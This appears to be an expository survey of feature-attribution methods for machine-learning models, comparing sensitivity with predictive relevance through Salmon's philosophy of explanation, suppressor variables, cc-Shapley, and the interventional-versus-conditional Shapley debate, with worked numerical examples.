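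The remaining exceptions also limit what an anchor reveals about particular inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with imperfect precision doesn't restrict its outputs on any given sample of inputs, because those inputs could be the exceptions. A perfect anchor does restrict them, and so does an imperfect one if the tree's depth is limited. This result is compatible with the user study, because a rule that is right 95% of the time helps people guess the output for typical inputs even though it doesn't guarantee the output for any one of them.

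### Salmon and statistical relevance

High precision alone doesn't make a condition relevant. If a bank approves 97% of all applicants, "the applicant's surname begins with a vowel" may well predict approval with 97% precision. The preference for coverage helps keep such irrelevant conditions out of rules, because a rule covers more applicants without them.

Philosophers of science had faced the same problem decades earlier. Carl Hempel held that a statistical explanation of an event should show that the event was highly probable. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied with the case of John Jones, who took vitamin C and recovered from his cold within a week. His recovery was highly probable given that he took vitamin C, but almost all colds clear up within a week without it.

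Wesley Salmon proposed that an explanation needs factors that change the probability, whether or not they make it high. Within a class A, such as people with colds, a property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

To explain an outcome, Salmon would use relevant properties to divide the class A into subclasses until no further property changes the probability of the outcome within any of them. He wanted these subclasses to be as broad as possible, for much the same reason that Ribeiro and colleagues prefer rules with high coverage.

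Salmon measured what such a division achieves by the mean squared error of using the overall probability in place of each subclass's own. In his example, half of a series of coin tosses use a two-headed coin and half use a two-tailed one. The overall probability of heads is ½, but it is 1 or 0 once someone knows which coin is in use, so the mean squared error is ¼. In the loan example, high income corresponds to the two-headed coin, and ¼ is the relevance of income calculated above. In a paper in the same 1971 book, the psychologist James Greeno instead measured the strength of an explanation in bits, as Shalizi recounts in *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*.

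The standard objection uses the barometer, which predicts storms without causing them. Its reading is statistically relevant to a storm, because a sudden drop makes one much more probable, but it doesn't seem to explain the storm. Salmon answered with an idea from his teacher Hans Reichenbach. A property D screens off C from B if

P(B | A, C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C)

Once someone knows that atmospheric pressure has dropped over a wide area, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm. Learning about the pressure can still change that probability for someone who has read the barometer, because the barometer may be faulty. The pressure drop therefore screens off the barometer reading, and Salmon's rule was to leave out any property that another one screens off.

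Income screens off savings in the loan example. The probability of approval is 1 for applicants with high income, whatever their savings, and 0.9 for applicants known only to have high savings. Salmon's rule therefore leaves savings out of the explanation, while the conditional Shapley value gives it 0.2. The two results differ because the Shapley formula also counts the order in which the clerk sees savings before income. So an account of importance based on prediction can leave out features that the model ignores, though people disagree about whether it should.

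Screening off doesn't always separate causes from symptoms. If income and savings agreed in every application, neither would screen off the other, and nothing in the bank's files would be a reason to prefer income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a more general problem. B screens off A from C if B causes both A and C, but also if A causes B and B causes C. Both causal structures produce the same pattern of statistical relevance, but changing A affects C only in the second.

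Salmon came to accept the objection. In 1978 he wrote that he no longer thought a collection of relevant factors was a complete explanation, "or much of anything in the way of an explanation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*). He thought an explanation also had to give the causes behind the statistical relations. By 1984 he had developed an account in which explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and collisions that led to it. He kept statistical relevance as one of two levels of explanation.

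The later account has trouble identifying which properties are relevant to an effect. When a cue ball strikes another ball, it carries both momentum and a smudge of chalk along a continuous path. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that tracing this path doesn't show that the second ball's motion depends on the momentum and not the chalk.

Shalizi points out that Salmon's original formulas don't distinguish observing that X has a value from setting X to that value. Salmon understood the difference and appealed to experiments when he discussed screening off, but his notation couldn't express it. Experimenters can't set the air pressure, but they can often determine which features a model uses by editing a few inputs.

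### What predictive relevance depends on

Predictive relevance depends on the input distribution. Suppose the bank keeps its model but attracts different applicants, so that income and savings agree in a fraction a of applications instead of 90%, with half of applicants still high on each. For an applicant with high income and high savings, the conditional Shapley value of savings is then ½(a − ½). This is 0.25 if the two always agree, 0.2 in the original example, 0 if they are independent, and negative if they usually disagree. In all these cases, editing the savings field has no effect on the output. A score based on prediction can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same.

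How much a feature tells about the output also depends on what else the observer knows. Learning the savings reduces the error by 0.16 for a clerk who knows nothing else and by 0 for a clerk who already knows the income. Similarly, in Salmon's birth control example, whether someone takes the pills is relevant to pregnancy among women but irrelevant once we know the person is a man. A Shapley value averages over every order in which an observer could learn the features, so it may not match the gain for any actual observer. For example, savings has a Shapley value of 0.08 for the reduction in squared error, but learning the savings doesn't reduce either clerk's error by that amount.

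Finally, the scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed conditional Shapley values with and without body mass index, which the model didn't use. When they included it, body mass index received credit and the other features' scores fell.

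Duplicate columns have the same effect. Suppose the bank's form records savings twice, once in dollars and once in euros, and the model still uses only income. For the applicant with high income and high savings, the conditional score of income falls from 0.3 to about 0.23, and each savings column gets about 0.13. As more copies are added, the score of income approaches 0.1 and the combined score of the savings columns approaches 0.4. The copies change only how credit is divided among the listed features. The relevance of savings as a set stays at 0.16 however many times the form records it, because extra copies don't improve the best prediction.

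## Cases where the two notions disagree

Sensitivity and predictive relevance can differ for three kinds of feature. A proxy feature predicts the output, but altering it doesn't change the output. A feature that acts through an interaction can change the output even if knowing that feature alone doesn't help predict the output. A suppressor also changes the output without predicting it, because its correlation with another feature hides its effect.

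| Feature | Does altering it change the output? | Does it predict the output alone? | Does it improve a prediction made from the other feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings in the loan example (proxy) | No | Yes | No |
| One switch of a staircase light (interaction) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carbohydrates in a diabetes test (suppressor) | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column matches the first in these cases, but not always. If income and savings had the same value in every application, knowing income would not improve a prediction made from savings, even though the model uses only income.

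### Proxies

In the loan example, savings predicts the bank's decision only because it correlates with income. Such correlations are the main worry in bias audits, where a postcode may stand in for race.

Many features in real data are informative alone but redundant once other features are known. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) studied how well features predict a real outcome. They split each feature's score into its contribution alone, the effect of interactions and the effect of its dependence on other features. In a dataset of about 6,500 wines, citric acidity was one of the best single predictors of quality, but leaving it out of the full set of ten measurements barely worsened the predictions, mainly because volatile acidity carries much of the same information.

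### Interactions

A staircase light often has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one turns the light on or off. Let x1 and x2 be the positions of the switches, each 0 or 1, and let the output be f = x1 XOR x2, which is 1 if the positions differ and 0 if they match. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other.

Flipping one switch changes the output on every input, so the sensitivity is as large as it can be. But someone who sees only the bottom switch learns nothing about the light, which is on half the time whichever way that switch points. Their best guess stays at ½ and their average squared error stays at 0.25. Someone who sees both switches makes no errors. (In bits, each switch alone carries zero and the pair carries one.)

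Shapley values capture this interaction because they also count what a feature adds once the other is known. When the light is on, the first switch considered adds 0 and the second adds 0.5, so averaging over both orders gives each switch 0.25. The conditional and interventional versions agree here because the switches are independent.

The two notions disagree completely only when the other switch is up exactly half the time. If the top switch is up 90% of the time, someone who sees the bottom switch down can predict that the light is on and be right 90% of the time. Flipping the bottom switch still has the same effect as before.

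Less extreme interactions are common. For example, a bank that approves anyone with high income or high savings follows a rule that contains an XOR:

(x1 OR x2) = ½x1 + ½x2 + ½(x1 XOR x2)

König and colleagues analyse a scaled version of this rule with two features that agree 75% of the time. The interaction accounts for 3 of the 15 units of variance in the output. They also find strong interactions in California house prices, where longitude and latitude each predict the price poorly alone but together give the exact location.

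Even the predictive relevance of every possible subset of features doesn't determine how the features act. König and colleagues show this with two functions of features that follow bell curves with variance 1:

- f = x1 + x2, with independent features
- f = x1 + x2 + √6 x1x2, with a correlation of 0.5 between the features

For both functions, each feature alone accounts for half the variance of the output, and together they account for all of it. In the second function, the interaction adds exactly as much joint relevance as the overlap between the features removes. But the sensitivities are quite different. Raising x1 by 1 always raises the first output by 1, while it changes the second by 1 + √6 x2, which is negative for about a third of inputs if the features have mean 0.

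### Suppressors

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who takes a blood glucose test for diabetes but has ignored the doctor's request to skip breakfast. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

C is the carbohydrate a patient eats at one breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. C and Y are independent.

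The best model subtracts the effect of breakfast. Let r = G − 0.4C. This corrected reading averages 85 in patients without diabetes and 125 in patients with it, and in both groups its standard deviation is 10. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of diabetes are

log(0.15/0.85) + [(r − 85)² − (r − 125)²] / (2 × 10²) = −1.735 + 0.4(r − 105)

Suppose the model returns the corresponding probability. For a patient with a glucose reading of 130, the output depends heavily on the carbohydrate field:

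| Recorded carbohydrates | Corrected reading r | Predicted probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 94 | 0.002 |
| 60 | 106 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 118 | 0.97 |

Editing the field from 60 to 30 therefore raises the output from 0.21 to 0.97. But carbohydrates are independent of the output as well as the disease. The output depends only on r, which equals 85 + 40Y + U and doesn't contain C. Someone who knows only that a patient ate 30 grams should guess 0.15, the same as for anyone else.

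The effect disappears because patients who eat less also have lower glucose. The lower glucose reduces the output by exactly as much as the lower carbohydrate entry raises it. A patient who had really eaten 30 grams less would have had a glucose reading of 118 instead of 130, and the model would still have returned 0.21.

Carbohydrates help predict the model's output even when the glucose reading is known. A reading of 130 alone implies a probability of 0.18, and the carbohydrate figure can move that close to 0 or close to 1. Carbohydrates therefore have nonzero conditional Shapley values. For a patient with a reading of 130 who ate 30 grams, the values are 0.42 for glucose and 0.40 for carbohydrates. For one with the same reading who ate 90 grams, the carbohydrate value is −0.09.

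Across many patients, high carbohydrate values tend to have negative scores. These scores reflect the fact that, among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, because the food accounts for the reading. Martin and Haufe point out that a reader could wrongly conclude from the scores that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Statisticians call glucose a collider because breakfast and diabetes both affect it. Comparing cases with the same value of a collider creates an association between its causes, even if they are independent in the population.

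Suppression is often partial in real data. In the wine dataset, sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite relationships with quality, so each one's relationship with quality looks weaker than it is until someone measures both.

### Weights and patterns

The weight of a feature in a linear model measures the output's sensitivity to that feature. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers against the common practice of reading a large weight as evidence that a feature carries information about the outcome. A surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

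In a simple example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The best model for recovering the brain signal subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equally large, although the second sensor records none of the brain signal.

An uninformative sensor can also have the larger weight. Suppose two sensors record a person in one of two equally common conditions. The first reading averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. The noise in the two sensors is correlated, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, because adding the second reading cancels some of the noise in the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition,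 compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone.

To find out where the signal appears, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into a pattern of association:

A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

W contains the weights, Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the features, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the model's outputs. If the model has only one output, ŝ, the pattern for feature i is

a_i = Cov(x_i, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

In the example, the difference between the conditions adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of the first sensor, which makes it 3.27. With weights (1, 2), the covariances with the output are

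- first sensor: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67
- second sensor: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of the output is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). The second sensor has the larger effect on the output but no association with it.

The loan example shows the reverse, because savings predicts the output but doesn't change it. The model reads only income, so the weights are (1, 0). The covariances with the output are 0.25 for income and 0.20 for savings. Dividing them by the output's variance, 0.25, gives the pattern (1, 0.8). Weights and patterns are proportional if the features are uncorrelated, but Haufe and colleagues note that this is hardly ever true of brain recordings.

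In tests of the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors each, the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true distribution of the signal, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the weights of the same classifiers. Computing each sensor's covariance with the condition worked about as well as the conversion. But a covariance describes one feature at a time, so this method would give zero to both switches of the staircase light.

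### The statistical association property

Later work turned the warning about weights into a requirement for explanations in general. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) defines this requirement as the statistical association property, which a method has if every feature X_j it marks as important is statistically dependent on the outcome Y.

Haufe and colleagues call this property necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of checking models and data, making scientific discoveries, and finding out what to change in the world. They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct for that rise. A doctor who sees age marked as important may wrongly infer that older people are more likely to have the disease.

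In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the scores that popular methods produce for the best linear model when one feature is a suppressor. The outcome z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is z plus noise, and the second, the suppressor, is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first.

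Most methods assigned importance to the suppressor, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, permutation importance, counterfactual explanations and both kinds of Shapley value. For example, with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the formulas give a weight of 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. Permutation importance is 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor.

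The pattern method gave the suppressor a score of zero, as did two methods based on the average output at each value of a feature. Shapley values based on R², the share of variance that a model explains, also gave it zero when Wilming and colleagues computed them from a single model with both features, but not when they fitted a new model for each subset of features.

An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and Anchors all failed to reject suppressors. It also noted that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may vary by field. Few real features are exactly independent of the outcome, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what score a nearly independent feature should get.

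These results show a flaw in the methods only if a score is supposed to indicate association with the outcome. Gradients and interventional Shapley values measure sensitivity, and the model's output changes when someone edits the suppressor, so a score of zero would be wrong. Conditional Shapley values measure prediction, but they include what the suppressor adds once the other feature is known, which is also not zero.

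The statistical association property can also hide faults in a model. Suppose a badly trained model approves every loan application with an even number and rejects the rest. An auditor would want to know that the application number completely determines the output, but a method with this property must give the number no importance because it is independent of repayment. The property suits questions about the outcome, and would have to be based on association with the model's output to suit questions about the model.

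### Adding causal knowledge

Scoring features one at a time avoids crediting suppressors, but it misses interactions. Martin and Haufe make this objection with an outcome that is the product of two independent features, Y = X1 × X2. Let each feature be −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average of Y is then 0 whatever the value of X1, so X1 alone looks irrelevant, but for someone who knows X2 it determines Y. This is the staircase light with different labels. (Martin and Haufe use the values 0 and 1, which don't work: the average of Y is then ½ if X1 is 1 and 0 if X1 is 0, so X1 alone does predict Y.)

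Their alternative, cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley", considers each feature together with the others but treats the others differently. The contribution of feature j in the context of a set of features S is

I_do(S)(X_j) = E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and the cc-Shapley value averages this over all the orders in which features can arrive:

φ_cc,j = (1/d!) × Σ_R I_do(S_R)(X_j)

As before, S_R is the set of features that come before feature j in the order R. The observer sees the value of feature j, but someone sets the features in S_R. Setting a feature here means changing it in the world, such as using an infusion to hold the patient's glucose at 130, rather than editing the model's input.

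If an infusion fixes the glucose level, the level no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate then says nothing about the disease, so carbohydrates score 0. Glucose contributes 0.03 when it comes first. After carbohydrates it contributes 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82, because nothing in the example causes both breakfast and diabetes, and setting breakfast therefore has the same effect on the prediction as observing it. For the patient who ate 30 grams, the scores change as follows:

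| Feature | Conditional Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Carbohydrates | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.42 |

The cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Martin and Haufe accept this as a consequence of treating a feature differently from its context. The values still reflect interactions. In the product example with X1 = X2 = 1, each feature gets ½.

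Martin and Haufe prove that a feature's cc-Shapley score is zero if the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, implies that the feature and the outcome are independent. They conclude that cc-Shapley has the statistical association property, provided that every independence in the data follows from the graph. That condition fails in the product example, where X1 causes Y but is independent of it. cc-Shapley gives X1 credit, which the property, taken literally, rules out. No method can always satisfy the property and also give credit for a pure interaction.

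One experiment used 3,000 random linear models with eight features each to measure how the relationship between one feature and the outcome changed when a second feature was added as context. If the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the relationship a great deal, but setting it left the relationship as it was.

Another simulation was built so that a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes. The conditional Shapley values for a high index were nevertheless negative, because glucose and average blood sugar are effects of both body mass and diabetes. The cc-Shapley values were positive. Martin and Haufe also applied cc-Shapley to measurements of eight proteins, where it gave scores closer to each protein's individual association with the target. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the correct scores for the proteins.

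The method needs a causal graph, which is the main obstacle to using it. In the linear simulations, an algorithm could recover the graph from the data, but it relied on the relationships being linear and the noise not following a bell curve. In general, different graphs can produce the same data, so choosing one requires expert knowledge. Martin and Haufe also assume that there are no hidden common causes, and they fit two models for every feature and every context, which quickly adds up to a lot of computation. Their method also doesn't show what happens if a clerk mistypes the carbohydrate field. It gives that field a score of 0, but the typing error could move the output from 0.21 to 0.97.

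### When the two notions agree

Sensitivity and predictive relevance agree about a feature that is independent of the others, if relevance means what the feature adds once the others are known. Under squared error, a formula connects the two:

error(rest) − error(all) = ½ E[(f(X_i, X_rest) − f(X_i′, X_rest))²]

The left side is how much better someone who knows all the other features can predict the output after also learning feature i. On the right, X_i′ is a second value of feature i, drawn at random from the inputs with the same X_rest. The right side is therefore half the average squared sensitivity. The two sides are equal because the left side is the variance of the output given the other features, and a variance equals half the average squared difference between two independent draws.

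In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) prove the corresponding result for predicting an outcome. They show that two popular methods measure the same thing. One method leaves a feature out, and the other replaces its value with another plausible value.

The formula also holds for correlated features, but correlation limits which changes it counts. In the loan example, learning the income of an applicant whose savings are already known reduces the error by 0.09. If income and savings always agreed, the reduction would be 0, because no applicant with the same savings would have a different income. If they were independent, the reduction would be 0.25. X_i′ could then be any income in the bank's files, so the right side would measure the same changes as permutation importance. Savings scores 0 in all three cases.

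If a feature is independent of the other features, it adds nothing to a prediction of the model's output exactly when replacing its value with others from the data doesn't change that output, except perhaps on inputs with probability zero.

A randomised experiment can create this independence. Suppose an analyst pairs each glucose reading with the carbohydrate entry of a randomly chosen patient and runs the model on the resulting pairs. Carbohydrates now predict the output on their own, with an average output of about 0.32 for entries of 30 grams and about 0.10 for entries of 90 grams. In the loan example, savings would no longer predict the decision if the savings column were shuffled in the same way.

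Randomising the switches of the staircase light changes nothing, because they were already independent. Neither switch alone predicts whether the light is on, but the two together do. Where randomising does make the two notions agree, they agree only on the randomised inputs, and savings still predicts the decision on the bank's real applications.

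## Should a feature the model ignores receive credit?

The bank's model never reads the savings field. For a loan applicant with high income and high savings, savings has an interventional Shapley value of 0 but a conditional Shapley value of 0.2. Researchers disagree about which value an explanation should report.

The dispute grew out of a mismatch between SHAP's definition and its software. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the method in 2017, defined it with the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, their software treated the features as independent and used the marginal expectation as an approximation. Aas, Jullum and Løland then set out to make the approximation more accurate. Janzing and colleagues objected that the marginal expectation was the right quantity to use and that the definition was wrong.

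### The argument for no credit

Their argument has four steps:

1. An attribution should say how far each input value is responsible for the difference between this output and the average output.
2. The inputs to a program are the causes of its output.
3. The effect of fixing some of the inputs is the marginal expectation.
4. Shapley values should therefore use the marginal expectation, and using the conditional expectation is a mistake.

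Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the program. This resolves a possible doubt about step 2, which is that the thing a model predicts is often a cause of the features rather than an effect. A disease raises a patient's true temperature, for example, but the program's output depends only on the entered values. Since editing one entry leaves the others alone, step 3 holds whatever the causal relations among the true features.

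In one example, two bits are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and a program returns the first bit, x1. The conditional Shapley value of the second bit is x1/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when the bits are 1 and −1/4 when they are 0. Its interventional Shapley value is always 0.

The conditional result is consistent with the Shapley formula's guarantee, which applies to v rather than f. With no bits known, v is 1/2. Once the second bit is known, v equals that bit, so knowing the bit changes v. Janzing and colleagues argue that the bit should receive credit only if the program f depends on it.

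Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that can't change the output. In their example, a model returns y² and ignores a second feature, x. Nearly all inputs are (x, y) = (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a very rare one is (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5, while the output for the rare input is 25. Since x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5, either value is enough to identify the rare input, so the conditional Shapley values split the difference of 22.5 equally and give the unused feature 11.25.

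Conditional scores could mislead fairness checks. If a rule forbids a model to use some feature, and the model doesn't use it, an auditor could still conclude from a conditional score that it does.

The problem also appeared in a real dataset. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of disease progression on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received conditional credit. Correlation may not explain all of that credit. Their basic calculation averages the output over patients who match exactly on the known features, so a measurement that occurs only once in the data matches only one patient. If all of a patient's measurements are unique, any one of them seems to predict the output perfectly, and all ten features get the same score whatever the model does.

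Even when the model uses a feature, the feature's conditional score can fall as the feature raises the output. One example is the model f = 100x + y with three equally common inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the conditional score of y from 16.1 to −7.9. The score falls because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so y = 0 implies a high output.

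Janzing and colleagues also compared interventional and conditional values experimentally for linear models, using simulated data and motion data from smartphones. The interventional values came out more accurate. But the experiments measured accuracy against β_i(x_i − μ_i), the formula for the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so they show how much the two kinds of value differ but can't show which kind is right.

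The first step in the argument is the weakest. Steps 2 and 3 establish that the marginal expectation answers a causal question about the program, but not that everyone who asks for an explanation is asking that question. Someone who wants to know what an applicant's savings indicate about the bank's decisions would find a score of zero misleading.

### The argument for some credit

The opposing argument starts from the inputs that the model receives in use. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, develop it most fully:

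1. An explanation should describe how the model behaves on realistic inputs.
2. The marginal expectation also depends on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs.
3. Two models that give the same output on every real input can therefore get different explanations.
4. Shapley values should use the conditional expectation, which depends only on real inputs.

Step 2 refers to inputs such as the 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the first two. Changing one feature alone almost always breaks that relation.

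Aas, Jullum and Løland made a similar argument about risk management. According to Sarpong and Commey, they objected that querying the model where there is no data can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

Suppose a loan form asks for both monthly and yearly income. One model uses the yearly figure, and another uses the monthly figure multiplied by 12. The two models make the same decision on every correctly completed form. Interventional Shapley values give all the credit to yearly income in the first model and to monthly income in the second. Conditional Shapley values give the two fields equal credit in both models.

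Frye and colleagues point out that the same trick can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. If the other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace the sex field with a formula that computes sex from those features. The model's decisions stay the same, but the interventional score for sex drops to zero.

Researchers tested how two kinds of score treat an ignored feature, using census records of about 49,000 people. A neural network predicted from 13 features whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 85% accuracy. The researchers then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched the sex field. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for more than 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its interventional score for sex was zero, but its conditional scores were similar to the original network's.

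The two networks were not quite the same, since a 1.5% disagreement would affect roughly 700 people. The interventional score of zero correctly describes the new network, because switching the sex field no longer has an effect. But the experiment gives reason not to treat such a zero as evidence that men and women receive different predictions less often than before. Treating it that way would be the opposite of the error Sundararajan and Najmi feared, in which an auditor accuses a model of using a feature it ignores.

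### Experiments with a known answer

Frye and colleagues also built a test in which they knew which features should get credit. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, z, which could take two opposite values. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of −z instead. A standard outlier detector identified the outliers with 100% accuracy.

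An explanation counted as correct if the first five features received the five highest scores. Interventional Shapley values failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for about two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often.

Interventional values failed because mixing records creates new outliers. Some replacement values come from records with the opposite hidden value. Compared with those records, an outlier's first five features look normal and its other fifteen look odd, so the fifteen get credit. An analyst could avoid much of this by taking replacements only from records with the same hidden value. The result is therefore evidence against drawing replacements from the whole population, not against measuring the effects of changes. But choosing similar records is already a step towards the conditional expectation.

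Another of their examples concerns scores for a whole dataset, which are supposed to divide a model's accuracy among its features. Think of the features as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment, each either 0 or 1, and of the outcome as death. The model's estimate of the risk is

risk = 0.2 + 0.7 × severity − 0.1 × treatment

Doctors mostly treat severe cases, so treated patients die more often than untreated ones. The conditional score for treatment is positive, because knowing that a patient had treatment helps predict death, but the interventional score is negative.

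The score is negative because the model lowers its estimate for treated patients, who die more often. Frye and colleagues blame the negative score on giving too much weight to rare combinations of features, but the formula is a simple sum, so treatment lowers the estimated risk by 0.1 at every severity, and the model does not behave oddly at rare combinations. The score gives the right direction for the effect of treatment on the output, but it does not measure how much accuracy the model would lose without the treatment field. A neural network that estimated the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from closely related weights and lengths also produced a large negative interventional score.

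Their data on drug use support the claim that conditional values measure prediction. A model used ten yes-or-no facts about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. The researchers also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten facts and calculated how much each fact improved accuracy on average. The original model's conditional values agreed with these averages. The two calculations should agree if a model's probabilities are exactly right, because its average output given some features is then the true probability of the outcome given those features, but they may not agree if the model is poor.

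Evidence from images is weaker. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, conditional values highlighted the pen strokes more clearly than interventional ones did. People may find such pictures easier to read, but that doesn't show that the pictures describe the network accurately.

The main objection to this side, which concerns step 1, is that a model's behaviour on unusual inputs can matter. Someone may mistype a field, the population may change, or a bank may remove a question from its form. If the bank removes the question about yearly income, one of the two income models stops working and the other keeps working. A method that must give both models the same explanation can't reveal that difference. Supporters of the conditional expectation can reply that a marginal average is a poor way to study these cases, because it mixes inputs that may soon occur with others that never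 will.

### Credit depends on the list of features

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two expectations a "catch-22". In their view, the marginal expectation makes explanations depend on how the model extrapolates, and the conditional expectation requires modeling how all the features are related. With d features, an exact calculation could involve 2^d distributions.

They also object that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst decides to list, as when the bank's form recorded savings twice. Suppose a model has features A and B, and C is an exact copy of B. Write Δ(A | B) for the amount that A adds to v when B is already known, and Δ(A | nothing) for the amount that A adds when it comes first. The conditional score of A is then

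- without C in the list: 1/2 Δ(A | nothing) + 1/2 Δ(A | B)
- with C in the list: 1/3 Δ(A | nothing) + 2/3 Δ(A | B)

The weights change because A comes before both copies in only a third of the possible orders. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless one that happens to match it, two audits of the same model could report different numbers.

The dependence on the list also explains another of Sundararajan and Najmi's complaints, that conditional scores don't add up when two models are added. In the example with the rare input (5, 5), they score the model y² with only y in the list, and y gets 22.5. In a second model, f = x, y isn't in the list and gets 0. In the combined model, y² + x, y gets 13.25 instead of 22.5. But if both features are in the list every time, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25.

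Interventional scores don't change when an analyst adds an unused feature to the list, but they have a related weakness when a model uses several copies of the same information. If B and C are copies, a model that uses only B and a model that uses the average of B and C give the same output on every real input, but B gets half as much credit in the second model. In either case, an analyst can score the copies as one group, but has to decide which features belong together.

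Some of the problems Kumar and colleagues raise occur even when features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features that each average zero. With any feature missing, the expected output is zero, so the features share the output equally. At the input (1, 1, 100), the output is 100 and each feature gets a third of it. Both kinds of Shapley value give this answer, which doesn't show that one feature's value is far larger than the others. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values aren't a general solution for measuring importance, and recommend methods designed for particular uses.

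### Causes among the features

One way to deal with copies and proxies is to use knowledge of which features cause which. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and two colleagues proposed in 2019, average over only some orders of the features, such as those in which causes come before their effects. If income causes savings, income always comes first, so in the loan example it receives the full 0.5, and savings, which adds nothing afterwards, receives 0.

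*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) uses these values to argue against the conditional approach. If savings cause income instead, savings come first and receive 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for income. Averaging the two cases gives the conditional Shapley values, 0.3 for income and 0.2 for savings. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats each feature as a cause of the other, and so treats correlation as causation. By comparison, he regards the marginal approach's impossible inputs as a practical difficulty that analysts can often reduce.

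The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the scores are supposed to describe causes. The conditional Shapley value is by definition an average over both orders, and each order can describe which feature a clerk learns first. A clerk who raises the estimated chance of approval after seeing high savings isn't assuming that savings cause income. Rozenfeld's argument assumes that explaining a prediction is always about causes, which is the point in dispute.

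Causal Shapley values, also called do-Shapley values, go further by following the effects of one feature on another. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, use the value function

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here, "do" means changing the features in the world and letting the consequences follow. Y can be a real outcome, such as a patient's pain, or the output of a model whose inputs are the feature values after those consequences. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for their value function, but by "do" they mean editing the program's inputs.

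For the loan model, the answer depends on why income and savings go together. High income may lead people to save, or savings may produce income, for instance through interest. Suppose that one of these explains the whole correlation. For the applicant with high income and high savings, the methods then give these scores:

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |
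| Asymmetric, if income causes savings | 0.5 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, if savings cause income | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| do-Shapley, if income causes savings | 0.5 | 0 |
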